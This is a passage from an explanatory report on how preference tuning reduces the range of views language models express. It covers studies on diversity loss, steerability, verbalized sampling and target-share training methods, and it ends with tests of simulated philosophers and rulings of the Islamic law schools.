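Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on variety. The developers used no KL penalty at this stage, and two correct answers to a checkable problem earn the same reward, so the training objective does not directly favor either one. Variety rose slightly in the Think line. It fell a little overall in the Instruct line, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the drop was 37 percent of the base model's level. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but solved only 50 to 61 percent of those problems, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80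 percent for Instruct.

### Which tasks lost the most

The 15 tasks covered summarization, programming, mathematics, following instructions, story writing, and questions on which people's values differ. Some of the largest losses in the Think line were 78 percent on PRISM, a collection of prompts on contested topics, and 79 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

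Word choice hardly narrowed. In story writing, the Think line's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader of several stories might notice the different wording and miss that the stories were much the same.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate these from real alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. On one programming test, less than 10 percent of the decline remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. In mathematics, 57 to 64 percent of the decline remained, and on a test of following instructions, 83 percent did. This method cannot separate mistakes from real alternatives in disputes within a tradition, because questions such as what the covenant means have no agreed answers to check against.

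A separate measure checks whether answers contradict one another. On PRISM prompts, which cover contested topics, the Think line's answers still contradicted one another on balance, even though their meanings had moved closer together. The Instruct line's answers no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think line's contradictions came from different positions or from incoherence. They also stress that their measures capture how much answers vary, but not which perspectives have disappeared.

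Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the Think line's written reasoning to see whether it had been narrowing the range of answers. Accuracy fell, by as much as 32 percent on some tasks, but variety did not recover except for small gains in story writing and following instructions. The narrowing therefore comes from what the models learned in training, and a user cannot undo it by turning off the reasoning.

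### Variation within and between simulated people

Murthy and colleagues compared models before and after preference tuning more directly. They used five pairs of seven-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in whether they had gone through preference tuning. In most pairs, both models had already been trained to follow instructions. To simulate many respondents with each model, the researchers described an invented person in the prompt, added unrelated text to it or raised the sampling temperature.

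In one test, each simulated person named a colour for each of 199 words, twice. Comparing the two answers shows whether individuals waver or hold steady views that differ from other people's. Human participants held steady, differing views, scoring 15.82 on a measure of how far variation between people diverges from variation within each person. No model came close to that score. The preference-tuned models generally scored the same as their counterparts or lower, except for two Gemma models at some temperatures.

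In the other test, human participants and models judged which of two animals, or two American politicians, was more similar to a third. Software then estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each. For human participants, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. It was much lower for most models, and preference tuning lowered it by about 0.08 on average. Unlike the human participants, the models did not show more variety about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may have targeted political subjects more heavily in tuning.

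Simulated people often disagreed in this test, but they rarely formed stable groups. In the river valley, such a model might produce both majority and downstream answers without representing a downstream faction whose members consistently reason from the covenant. Describing a person in the prompt increased variety less than adding unrelated or scrambled sentences did. The variety from scrambled text is of little use to a critic, who needs to know what real opponents think.

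The models were small and the tasks simple, and the researchers had to leave out some models that gave too many invalid answers. Still, the design isolates preference tuning better than a comparison with a base model would, and the results suggest that the tuning itself reduces variety.

### Do tuned answers combine the missing views?

A model's answers can vary less without covering fewer views, as with the list model described earlier. Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuning often gathers into one response what a base model spreads over many.

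Researchers compared the seven-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. On the contested questions, tuning raised the average overlap in wording between answers to the same question from 0.17 to 0.36, and the average length from 37 to 412 words. The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model shifted strongly toward presenting both sides, and its repeated answers to the same question were more consistent.

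The researchers then checked whether tuning had removed useful material. For each question, they used GPT-4 to rate each of five base-model answers on how helpful it was and how much of its content the chat model's answer covered. Base-model answers with content missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful. Some were off topic, and one example was a block of computer code. They concluded that tuning had mostly removed poor answers and combined the good ones.

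They also prompted the base model with examples of the chat model's answers and summaries of what it would say. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five base-model answers overlapped with a chat answer about as much as two chat answers overlapped with each other (0.33 versus 0.34). This suggests that tuning selects a way of answering that the base model had already learned.

This reading is compatible with the formula for preference tuning, which concentrates probability on whichever answer raters score highest. Raters may well score a two-sided answer above a one-sided one. The reading also weakens the evidence from Karouzos and colleagues on contested topics, because they measured variety between answers rather than within each one.

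However, it does not explain the results of Murthy and colleagues, because a simulated person who has to name one colour or choose one of two animals cannot combine several answers into one. The same applies when a user asks a model for a single recommendation or a vote.

The tests were also unlikely to detect the loss of a rare view. A view that a base model gives 5 percent of the time has only a 23 percent chance of appearing in five answers, and the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which would make it even rarer. If GPT-4 rated a blunt minority answer as unhelpful, the absence of that view from the chat model's answer would count as an improvement. And the researchers could label an answer about the river "both" if it set "all of it" against "half of it" and never mentioned the covenant.

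Lake, Choi and Durrett found no evidence that tuning systematically suppressed particular viewpoints in their data, but they warn against assuming that this holds for high-stakes subjects. They did not study views that the base model already lacked.

Whether a combined answer includes a minority view depends partly on what raters notice. A rater who has never heard of the downstream reading has no reason to mark down an answer that omits it, and may prefer that answer because it is shorter. If 55 percent of raters chose the shorter answer for that reason, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before tuning would, after tuning with β at 0.1, omit the downstream reading 88 percent of the time.

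## Whether silenced views can be recovered, and in what proportion

A critic who knows of a view may still get it from a model by asking for it, even when preference tuning has nearly removed that view from the model's answers to plain questions. If the model can't express the view even on request, the critic needs another source.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which the model becomes worse at adopting other perspectives when told to. In the paper's experiments, one-sided training caused both, and brief retraining reversed most of the steerability loss.

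### Training models toward one side

The experiments used 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question has two reasonable answers, which express opposite poles of one of six dimensions that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures.

| Dimension | Low pole | High pole |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Equal voice, leaders open to question | Deference to leaders |
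| Individual and group | Loyalty to the group | Personal choice |
| Uncertainty | Flexibility | Predictability |
| Success | Cooperation and quality of life | Competition and status |
| Time | Past and present commitments | Thrift and adaptation for the future |
| Enjoyment | Restraint | Indulgence |

One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each pole of each dimension, the researchers trained a separate copy of a model to prefer that pole, which meant twelve runs per model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on example answers. They also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama. They trained on 1,417 of the questions and tested on the rest, which included every question about work or family.

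The researchers measured the default by asking each question without naming a principle. They measured steering by describing one pole as a principle and ordering the model to follow it. They measured recognition by asking which answer better matched the principle, whatever the model would choose. A model passed a steering or recognition question only if it gave the right answer for both poles. The table shows Llama's average results on the test questions, in percent.

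| Llama 3.1 | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Follows both principles | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognizes both principles | 76 | 11 | 94 |

Steerability fell quickly. After 48 updates, about a tenth of one pass through the training questions, Llama followed both principles on only 27 percent of the test questions. Training had included no questions about work or family, but the results for those subjects were almost the same as for the others. The models had learned a general preference for one pole.

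Preference tuning had similar effects. Dierking and colleagues define β the other way round, so their DPO settings correspond to KL penalty weights between 2 and 0.05. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely to one side at every weight. It still followed both principles on more than 80 percent of questions at a weight of 2, but on fewer than 25 percent at 0.05. A model with a one-sided default can therefore remain steerable, but a weight within the range that developers commonly use made the default one-sided and the model unsteerable.

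For RLHF, the researchers also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on some training questions. With the smallest penalty, Llama chose the trained pole by default on 92 percent of questions when raters were unanimous and 93 percent when they favoured the other pole on a quarter of the training questions. The reward models had generalized the majority's preference and usually scored its answer higher. With a 55–45 split, Llama chose the trained pole on 70 percent of questions. These RLHF results are less reliable than the others because the tuned models put, on average, less than half of their probability on the two answer letters.

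### Lost knowledge or a fixed habit?

A model that doesn't follow an instruction may be unable to identify the answer the principle calls for, or it may be able to identify that answer but still give another. Dierking and colleagues designed the recognition test to distinguish these cases. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, so they conclude that refusal explains only a small share of the loss.

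Their scores also fit another explanation, that the models acquired a habit of choosing one kind of answer without forgetting what the other kind means. A model that guessed separately for each principle would pass about 25 percent of the recognition questions, since it has to be right twice. Llama passed only 11 percent, which suggests that it often picked the trained pole's answer whichever principle the prompt described.

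The free-text results support this reading. The researchers removed the answer options, asked for a few sentences, and had GPT-5.6 Luna rate each response from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When told to argue for the pole that training had opposed, the original Llama scored 6.28 and the fully trained versions averaged 5.12. The trained versions still leaned toward that pole, though less firmly, whereas in multiple choice they almost never selected its answer. In free text, the loss of steerability after RLHF also depended more on the length of training than on the penalty. Models trained with weak pressure toward the rewarded pole ended up less steerable than those trained with strong pressure.

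The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions for both poles. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90 percent after a few updates, and the models kept most of their trained default. In free text, steerability rose above its original level. This quick recovery suggests the models still had most of what they needed to represent the opposing pole.

The treatment had side effects. In one of the twelve runs, the default fell to 35 percent, and in another only 21 percent of the free-text answers were usable. The steering and recognition prompts also had similar wording, so practice on one may have directly improved performance on the other. Dierking and colleagues do not claim to have shown that losing recognition causes a loss of steerability.

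Two other results make that causal claim less likely. Before any training, Llama followed both principles on 88 percent of questions but recognized both on only 76 percent, so on at least 12 percent it followed a principle it had not recognized. In a smaller experiment with political questions from Pew surveys, the researchers trained Llama toward the majority position of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent, while steerability fell from 46 to 31 percent. Recognition training then raised both to about 65 percent.

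Dierking and colleagues present this as a controlled test of one-sided training, not a description of deployed models, whose developers train them on many values at once. They ran each configuration only once and do not extend their claims to cultural behaviour outside the test questions. They also point out that following an explicitly stated principle is a simple task, and that users rarely say which principle applies. For evidence about released models, they cite Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across many tasks.

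The results for minority views are encouraging but limited. Collectivism and individualism both appear throughout the pretraining text, so the models had plenty to recover. If a model barely learned a view in pretraining, recognition training may have nothing to restore. Developers also have to know about a view before they can write recognition questions for it.

### Asking for several answers at once

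Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, they ask the model for several answers with a probability for each. The method relies on the idea that different requests have different typical answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) argues that a tuned model asked for a joke about coffee gives the most typical joke, while the typical response to a request for five jokes is a list. If the request also asks for probabilities, the typical response is an estimate of how common each joke is, which can come close to what the model learned in pretraining.

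"Verbalized Sampling" tests whether asking a model for several answers with their probabilities recovers variety that direct requests miss. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave states with probabilities, the average over ten trials closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12). In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more.

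A computer program can also help by making the random choice. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) cites research in which models were better at inferring a probability distribution than at sampling from it.

A variant of the prompt asks only for responses with a probability below 10 percent each. In the river valley, this would exclude the majority view (70 percent) and the half-share view (25 percent), so a critic could reach the downstream view without having heard of it. But no other view the villagers hold meets the condition, so a model that has to supply five answers would fill the other four places with rewordings of the downstream view or with views that nobody holds, such as the water auction. The user would need another source to tell which answers matched views the villagers hold.

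Verbalized sampling may help for some reason other than the probabilities it asks for. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that, on the simple questions described earlier, the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered fewer of the correct answers than a plain request for every answer. The verbalized-sampling prompt reached 77.6 percent of them with GPT-4o and 89.3 percent with the small Llama model.

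Prompts of this kind also fail to recover some of the variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tested a method that replaces some layers of a tuned model with the same layers from its pretrained version. On open-ended questions, this increased the variety of correct answers in three model families, even when combined with verbalized sampling. The method requires the parameters of both versions, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

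### Rewarding variety during training

Developers can instead change the objective in preference tuning. Slocum and colleagues observe that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = −H(π) + H(π, π₀).

H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model's answers, and H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which grows when the tuned model gives answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The usual penalty gives both the weight β, so a developer who wants less influence from the starting model also has to accept less variety. Soft preference learning separates the weights and maximizes

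average score + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π₀).

When a share p of raters prefers an answer to its only rival, the best model gives that answer with probability proportional to π₀^(β/α) × p^(1/α). If α equals β, this is ordinary preference tuning. If α is 1 and β is small, the result is close to the raters' own split. For the river valley, where the starting model and the raters are both split 70, 25 and 5 percent, α = 1 and β = 0.1 would give shares of about 73, 23 and 4 percent.

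Soft preference learning resembles raising the sampling temperature, but for whole answers instead of single tokens. It keeps the most preferred answers the most likely and makes the others less rare. Raising the temperature for single tokens lets small errors accumulate over a long text. If a higher temperature raised the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1 to 1 percent, the share of 200-token answers without one would fall from 82 to 13 percent.

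Slocum and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with this method and compared it with DPO at various temperatures. Their method gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality on all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures. Quality still fell as diversity rose, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1. Full proportionality therefore reduced quality, perhaps because some disagreement among raters is random error.

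They also tested the method on mathematics problems, allowing up to 128 attempts at each. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, the more varied model solved 10 percent more than DPO, because some problems need an approach the model rarely tries. Such an approach is useful if it solves the problem, however few people favor it. But a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and discard failed attempts, and no program can do this for the downstream reading of the covenant.

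### Setting a target for each view

Soft preference learning takes its proportions from the raters. Dierking and colleagues propose a method, stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses them. The developer lists the perspectives on a question and sets a target share q for each. If p stands for the shares in the model's answers, training maximizes

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ × KL(p ‖ q),

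where λ is the weight on missing the target. The new term depends only on how often each perspective appears. Within each perspective, the best model therefore chooses among answers exactly as it would after ordinary preference tuning. If ordinary tuning would give a perspective the share t, its new share is proportional to

t^(β/(β+λ)) × q^(λ/(β+λ)).

This is a geometric interpolation, a weighted average of the two shares' logarithms, and it moves toward the target as λ grows. For the river valley, with β at 0.1 and the villagers' own proportions as the target, the downstream view would rise from about one answer in four trillion to 0.6 percent with a λ of 1, and to 4 percent with a λ of 10.

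Unlike in ordinary tuning, every view with a positive target keeps a positive share however small β becomes, as long as λ is fixed. Adding paraphrases of an answer doesn't change its perspective's share if they have the same score and split the original answer's starting probability between them. This avoids the problem that paraphrases cause for ordinary reward models.

One language model judges whether a prompt is relevant to the dimension, and another places each answer on a seven-point scale. The training program counts how often each position has appeared recently and adds reward for answers whose position is rarer than the target specifies. In one of two runs, Dierking and colleagues rewarded competitive answers and set a target for views on authority that put most of the weight near the two extremes. The model's preference for competition rose from 43 to 97 percent, and its divergence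 from the target on authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, they rewarded indulgence and set a target for individualism. Divergence from that target fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both subjects.

These runs pooled answers across all relevant questions, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider pooling reasonable because what matters in use is how often perspectives appear across many prompts. A critic would consider it a serious weakness, because a model could give the majority view on every question about droughts and reach the minority's share by giving its view on questions about festivals.

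The method also cannot improve the answers that represent a view. If the model's only version of the downstream view is a plea for generosity, a higher target will just produce more such pleas. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether the method preserves steerability.

### A different model for each user

Another approach abandons the search for one set of proportions that suits everybody. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a single reward model serves an average user who may not exist. Developers could split the reward into a part that all users share and a part for each person. They could also store a small set of extra parameters for each user, send requests to specialized modules, or put the user's stated preferences and past conversations in the prompt. Gârbacea cites gains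 of 15 to 30 percent over non-personalized models on LaMP, a set of tests for personalization.

In her view, personalization helps people with minority preferences without making the model worse for the majority. This is plausible for preferences about length or technical detail, because a beginner loses nothing when an expert gets a denser explanation.

Disputes within a tradition are different because dissenters want to persuade people who disagree with them. If a developer trained one reward model on the preferences of downstream families and another on those of upstream farmers, each tuned model would almost always give its group's reading, as in the Malaysian example. The families would no longer have to search for their view, but the farmers would almost never come across it. Amos preached to the people he was accusing, and a model trained on their preferences would have been unlikely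 to repeat his message to them.

Gârbacea acknowledges that personalization risks creating filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with, and locking in users' current values. She proposes limiting personalization so that universal safety rules still apply. Those rules would not by themselves require a model to tell a farmer about the covenant. Developers could personalize language and level of detail while using the same range of views for everyone, but they would again have to choose that range.

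### What share should a one percent view get?

If the target is the population's own proportions, a view held by 1 percent of members would appear in 1 percent of answers, and a user would need 299 independent answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. But the view's usefulness to a critic depends on the standard it appeals to and the fault it reveals, not on how many people hold it.

To compare the alternatives, suppose that the 5 percent in the river dispute who would keep none of the water have different reasons. Four percent rely on the covenant. The other 1 percent say that upstream ancestors forced the covenant on the families they had dispossessed, so it never gave the upstream villages a right to the river. A user asks a model to comment on an upstream village's plan to keep the whole river during a drought, and the model gives one view per answer.

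An equal target gives each view the same share. A reason-based target gives more weight to views that raise something the plan has not addressed. Suppose a judge gives no points to a reason the plan already relies on, two points to an objection based on a standard everyone recites, and one point to any other objection members hold. The target shares, in percent, would be as follows.

| View and reason | Proportional | Equal | Reason-based |
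|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, because a village must feed itself | 70 | 25 | 0 |
| Keep half, because neighbours should share hardship | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Keep none, because the covenant requires it | 4 | 25 | 50 |
| Keep none, because the covenant was unjust | 1 | 25 | 25 |

With the proportional target, a user would need 74 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the covenant argument. The equal target reduces this to 11 and the reason-based target to 5.

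The proportional target has the advantage of showing how common each view is. It also gives little space to eccentrics, who may be few because their arguments are bad. But a group can also be small because of the wrong it complains about. If many downstream families left the valley when their fields dried up, fewer people remain to invoke the covenant, and a proportional target would give their complaint less space.

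The equal target protects small groups without requiring anyone to judge their arguments, but its effect depends heavily on how the developer counts the views. If the developer counted rulings instead of reasons, the two views that would keep none of the water would share a third of the answers. Under stance-distribution matching, the reward model determines which answers are chosen within a perspective, so the model could meet the two views' joint target by giving only the covenant argument and omitting the 1 percent view.

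The reason-based target fits this user's request best, since an objection to the plan is more useful than a repetition of it. It would be a poor choice for a villager who asks what the accepted rule is, because the majority's answer would never appear. Its weights also depend on who is judging. Someone loyal to the upstream villages might say that the 1 percent have left the tradition by rejecting its founding agreement, while someone else might say that their appeal to an old injustice expresses the tradition's most neglected ideal.

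How often a view appears in a model's answers and how much support they attribute to it are separate choices. A model could include the 1 percent view in a quarter of its answers, each time with a note that very few villagers hold it. This would meet Rabbi Judah's requirement that people know an opinion was overruled, without making the opinion hard to find. It works only if the stated level of support is correct.

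### Who would choose the target

Developers can also wrongly expect a model's answers to match the target they set. The two experiments with stance-distribution matching used a β of 0.01 and a λ of 1. Suppose a developer used these weights for the river dispute, and both the starting model and the raters matched the villagers' proportions. An equal target would then produce shares of 70, 25, 4 and 1 percent, while a proportional target would produce about 88, 11, 0.3 and 0.02 percent. The raters' preferences shift the result away from the target, so a developer who wanted proportional answers would have to set an equal target or use a much larger λ.

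The remedies differ in who sets the proportion of views. Raters set it in soft preference learning, each user sets it in personalization, and the developer sets it in stance-distribution matching. When a model is fine-tuned on survey answers, the people surveyed set it. Skobelev and colleagues found that this fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety. Dierking and colleagues leave the choice of target to future research.

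No formula makes this choice neutral. Halpern and colleagues showed that even ordinary reward models tend to favour compromises. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, according to which no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, but still concludes that every method of aggregation favours some values over others.

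A survey of members seems fairer than a developer's guess, but someone has to decide who counts as a member. Counting only the valley's current residents would exclude the families who left. A tradition's authorities know its disputes well, but they may set the target at zero for a view they have rejected. Dissenters would know which of their arguments matter most, though they have an interest in making their group look larger.

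Members could check these decisions if developers published the list of views, the target for each and the people they consulted. A downstream family could then see whether the list left out its covenant argument or combined it with a plea for generosity. Without the list, the family could discover an omission only by asking the model many questions.

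## Disagreement within a tradition: tests on academic philosophy and Islamic law

Setting a target for each view in a tradition requires knowing how its members divide. A model used in place of those members has to reproduce disagreements within groups as well as between them. Researchers have tested models on academic philosophers, who answer surveys about their disagreements, and on the schools of Islamic law, whose jurists have recorded theirs for more than a thousand years.

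One fault to look for is within-group flattening, in which a model distinguishes between groups but makes the members of each group too similar.

### How totals can hide flattening

Suppose the river valley has equal numbers of upstream and downstream villagers, and someone asks them whether upstream villages should pay for the water they keep. Forty percent of upstream villagers and 60 percent of downstream villagers say yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance of all the answers is 0.25, and it has two parts:

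total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups.

The group averages, 0.4 and 0.6, each lie 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.01. The variance within each group is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. So 96 percent of the disagreement is among people on the same side of the valley.

Now suppose that in a model's answers, 5 percent of upstream villagers and 95 percent of downstream villagers say yes. Half of all villagers still say yes, and the total variance is still 0.25, but only 19 percent of it is now within groups. The model would pass any test that pooled the answers, even though the share of upstream villagers who think their own side should pay has fallen from 40 percent to 5 percent. A connected critic would be one of these dissenting villagers, or would at least want to quote them.

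### Simulating 277 philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) looked for this fault in a "silicon sample" of philosophers, a set of survey answers that a language model gives while playing many different people. They used the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which asked professional philosophers about 100 disputed questions and received 1,785 responses.

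The researchers collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers. For each one, they told a model to answer as a philosopher with that person's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, and compared its answers with those on the philosopher's profile. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models and a fine-tuned version of one of these, Llama 3.1.

On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the variance in the philosophers' answers to a question averaged 0.062. For the models, the average ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude, so the variance among the philosophers' answers was 1.4 to 2.4 times as high as among the models' answers. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher.

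The models also tied philosophers' views closely to their specialisms. GPT-5.1 produced the strongest link, a correlation of 0.93 between specializing in the philosophy of biology and accepting the biological view of personal identity, which holds that someone remains the same person by remaining the same living organism. The specialism and the view have similar names, but the full survey reports no significant link between them. The strongest link in that survey, between specializing in metaphysics and accepting heavyweight realism, was 0.29.

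Squaring such a correlation gives the share of the variance that lies between the specialists and everyone else. That share is 86 percent for GPT-5.1's strongest correlation and 8 percent for the survey's. However, the strongest correlation among the 277 philosophers was 0.57, or about 33 percent of the variance, which is a fairer comparison because small samples produce some strong correlations by chance. The average correlation was no stronger in the models (0.08 to 0.09) than among these philosophers (0.10), so the exaggeration was concentrated in particular pairs.

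One such pair is ancient philosophy and an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept that account. Across the seven models, the average gap was 69 points. Many of these specialists disagree with Aristotle, but most of them were missing from the models' output.

Flattening may also affect the link between specializing in philosophy of religion and accepting theism, which Shi and Haupt count as accurate. In the full survey, 77.8 percent of these specialists accepted theism, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. GPT-5.1 reproduced the link with a correlation of 0.88. But if 5 percent of philosophers specialize in religion, the survey's gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. On a yes-or-no scale, a correlation of 0.88 would require nearly every specialist, and only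 1 or 2 percent of everyone else, to accept theism. The model would match the majority view in each group but produce almost no theists who work on logic or ethics.

### How much the design explains

Shi and Haupt set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time. Suppose a model gives physicalism, the view that everything is physical, a 70 percent probability for each of 100 similar profiles. All 100 simulated philosophers accept it at temperature 0, whereas about 30 would not at temperature 1. Philosophers with similar profiles may disagree for reasons the profiles don't list, so a simulation needs some randomness to reproduce their disagreement. This setting may therefore explain part of the lost variance, and the researchers leave higher temperatures to future work. More randomness alone is unlikely to restore all of it, since Murthy and colleagues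 found too little stable disagreement between simulated people even at higher temperatures.

Missing answers make the comparison with people less certain. The 277 philosophers left 81 percent of the questions blank, perhaps because they mainly answered questions on which they had firm views. If everyone who skipped a question would have given the average answer, the human variance would fall from 0.062 to about 0.012, below that of every model. That assumption is extreme, but the true variance could still be well below 0.062.

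Some specialist groups in the sample had fewer than five members. In a group of four, one person's answer changes the result by 25 percentage points, so the sample cannot establish that a link is absent among human philosophers. In the full survey, which gives better evidence, the gap for ancient philosophy was still far smaller than in the models.

The results also depend on how the researchers score the answers. On their project page, Shi and Haupt report a variance of 0.071 for people and 0.020 to 0.040 for models, so the variance for people is 1.8 to 3.6 times as high. The page and the paper describe different rules for choosing which option to score when a question has several, which may explain why their figures differ. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) argues that silicon samples need careful decisions of this kind to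 be used effectively. Under both rules, people vary more than models, but the size of the difference changes.

The models did worst on religion. Even with information about each philosopher's career, their typical error on arguments for theism was 0.45 on the 0-to-1 scale. The philosophers' variance on that topic was about 0.17, so predicting the average human answer for everyone would have given a smaller typical error, about 0.41.

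### Training on the philosophers' own answers

Shi and Haupt also tried to improve Llama 3.1 with DPO. They took 3,434 answers that 226 philosophers gave in an earlier survey from 2009 and paired each with its opposite. They then trained the model to prefer the real answer, with β set to 0.1.

| Llama 3.1 | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Variance per question | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| Entropy of answers | 0.66 | 0.61 |
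| Strongest link between specialism and view | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Typical error on the philosophy of religion | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Divergence from human pattern of correlations | 0.155 | 0.062 |

The last row compares how strongly answers to different questions correlate. For example, physicalist philosophers tend to be atheists. After DPO, the overall spread of such correlations was much closer to the human one, and the strongest stereotype weakened slightly. But the model now gave the same answer for all 277 philosophers on 15 questions, including whether mental states are brain states. Its answers about functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, became much more varied.

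The loss of variety probably stems from the training data. The 2009 answers came without demographic details, so the model could not learn which kinds of philosopher held which views. When two philosophers disagreed, one comparison rewarded an answer and another penalized it, and tuning with such a small β tends to turn a modest majority into a near-certainty. Shi and Haupt suggest that the small amount of data may also have contributed. Training on philosophers' real disagreements was not enough to teach the model to reproduce them.

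### Surveys of the wider public

Philosophers are an unusual group, but studies of voters have found similar problems. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) named their paper *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, after the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "one" in phrases such as "one doesn't do that". They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer questions on abortion and unauthorized immigration from a 2020 survey of American voters. The models severely underrepresented minority opinions.

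Their answers about a whole group were also inconsistent with their answers about its subgroups. Suppose a model predicts that every Democratic woman favours a policy and every Republican woman opposes it. If the two groups are the same size, it should predict that half of women favour the policy. But when asked about women in general, it might predict that all of them do. A researcher's results would then depend on how finely the prompts divided the population.

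Li and colleagues suggest that models favour the most common answer because it is the most accurate guess about an individual. If 60 percent of a group hold one view, always guessing that view is right 60 percent of the time. Guessing it for a random 60 percent of the people and the other view for the rest is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. Making the most accurate guess about each individual can therefore misrepresent the group by leaving out the view held by the other 40 percent.

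*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from current frontier models estimate average opinions moderately well but still understate how much opinions vary. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) found that simulated people liked too many things and that their cultural tastes had little of the usual connection with social position. A model may flatten a group into a caricature, making its members too alike while exaggerating the group's distinctiveness, as with the philosophers, or it may make nearly everyone alike.

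### Legitimate disagreement in Islamic law

Sunni Muslims have four main schools of law: the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. All four rely on the Qur'an and on hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did, but they use different methods to interpret and weigh these sources. Jurists call disagreement among qualified scholars *ikhtilaf*, and they regard much of it as legitimate. According to a well-known hadith, a judge who makes a sincere effort earns two rewards for a correct ruling and one for a mistaken ruling. But jurists generally do not reopen matters they consider settled by an unambiguous text or by consensus.

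The Mishnah records overruled opinions in case a later court needs them, whereas the Sunni schools keep several rulings in force at once. A model can misrepresent the Sunni arrangement by presenting one school's ruling as the Islamic position. It can also describe each school correctly in outline but leave out the arguments among its jurists.

Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, tested whether models can distinguish between the schools. Their dataset, FiqhQA, has 120 questions on subjects such as prayer, fasting, pilgrimage and marriage, with an answer from each of the four schools in Arabic and English. The answers come from an authoritative Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law.

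One question is whether Muslims may hold the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Muhammad did so in Medina for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had sheltered Muslim refugees. The schools agree that this happened but disagree about what follows from it:

| School | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi, Maliki | Not prescribed | The prayer for the Najashi was a special privilege of the Prophet |
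| Shafi'i, Hanbali | Prescribed | Authentic hadiths establish it, and a claim of special privilege needs evidence |

The main question is who has to prove that the Prophet's prayer was an exception. In a Hanafi congregation of migrants whose parents are dying abroad, a member who wants to hold the funeral prayer for them could point out that Hanafis, too, generally treat the Prophet's conduct as an example to follow. The member could then ask what evidence makes this act an exception. Others could reply that many of his companions died far from Medina and that no comparable prayers for them are on record. Both sides would be arguing from sources the whole congregation accepts. A model that output only "Hanafis do not hold this prayer" would be right about the ruling but would give the member no arguments to use.

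A model could also get half of this question right by always answering that the prayer is prescribed, which is correct for the Shafi'is and Hanbalis and wrong for the others. On questions where all four schools agree, a model could score full marks while ignoring the name of the school. An accuracy figure that combines both kinds of question therefore overstates how well a model separates the schools.

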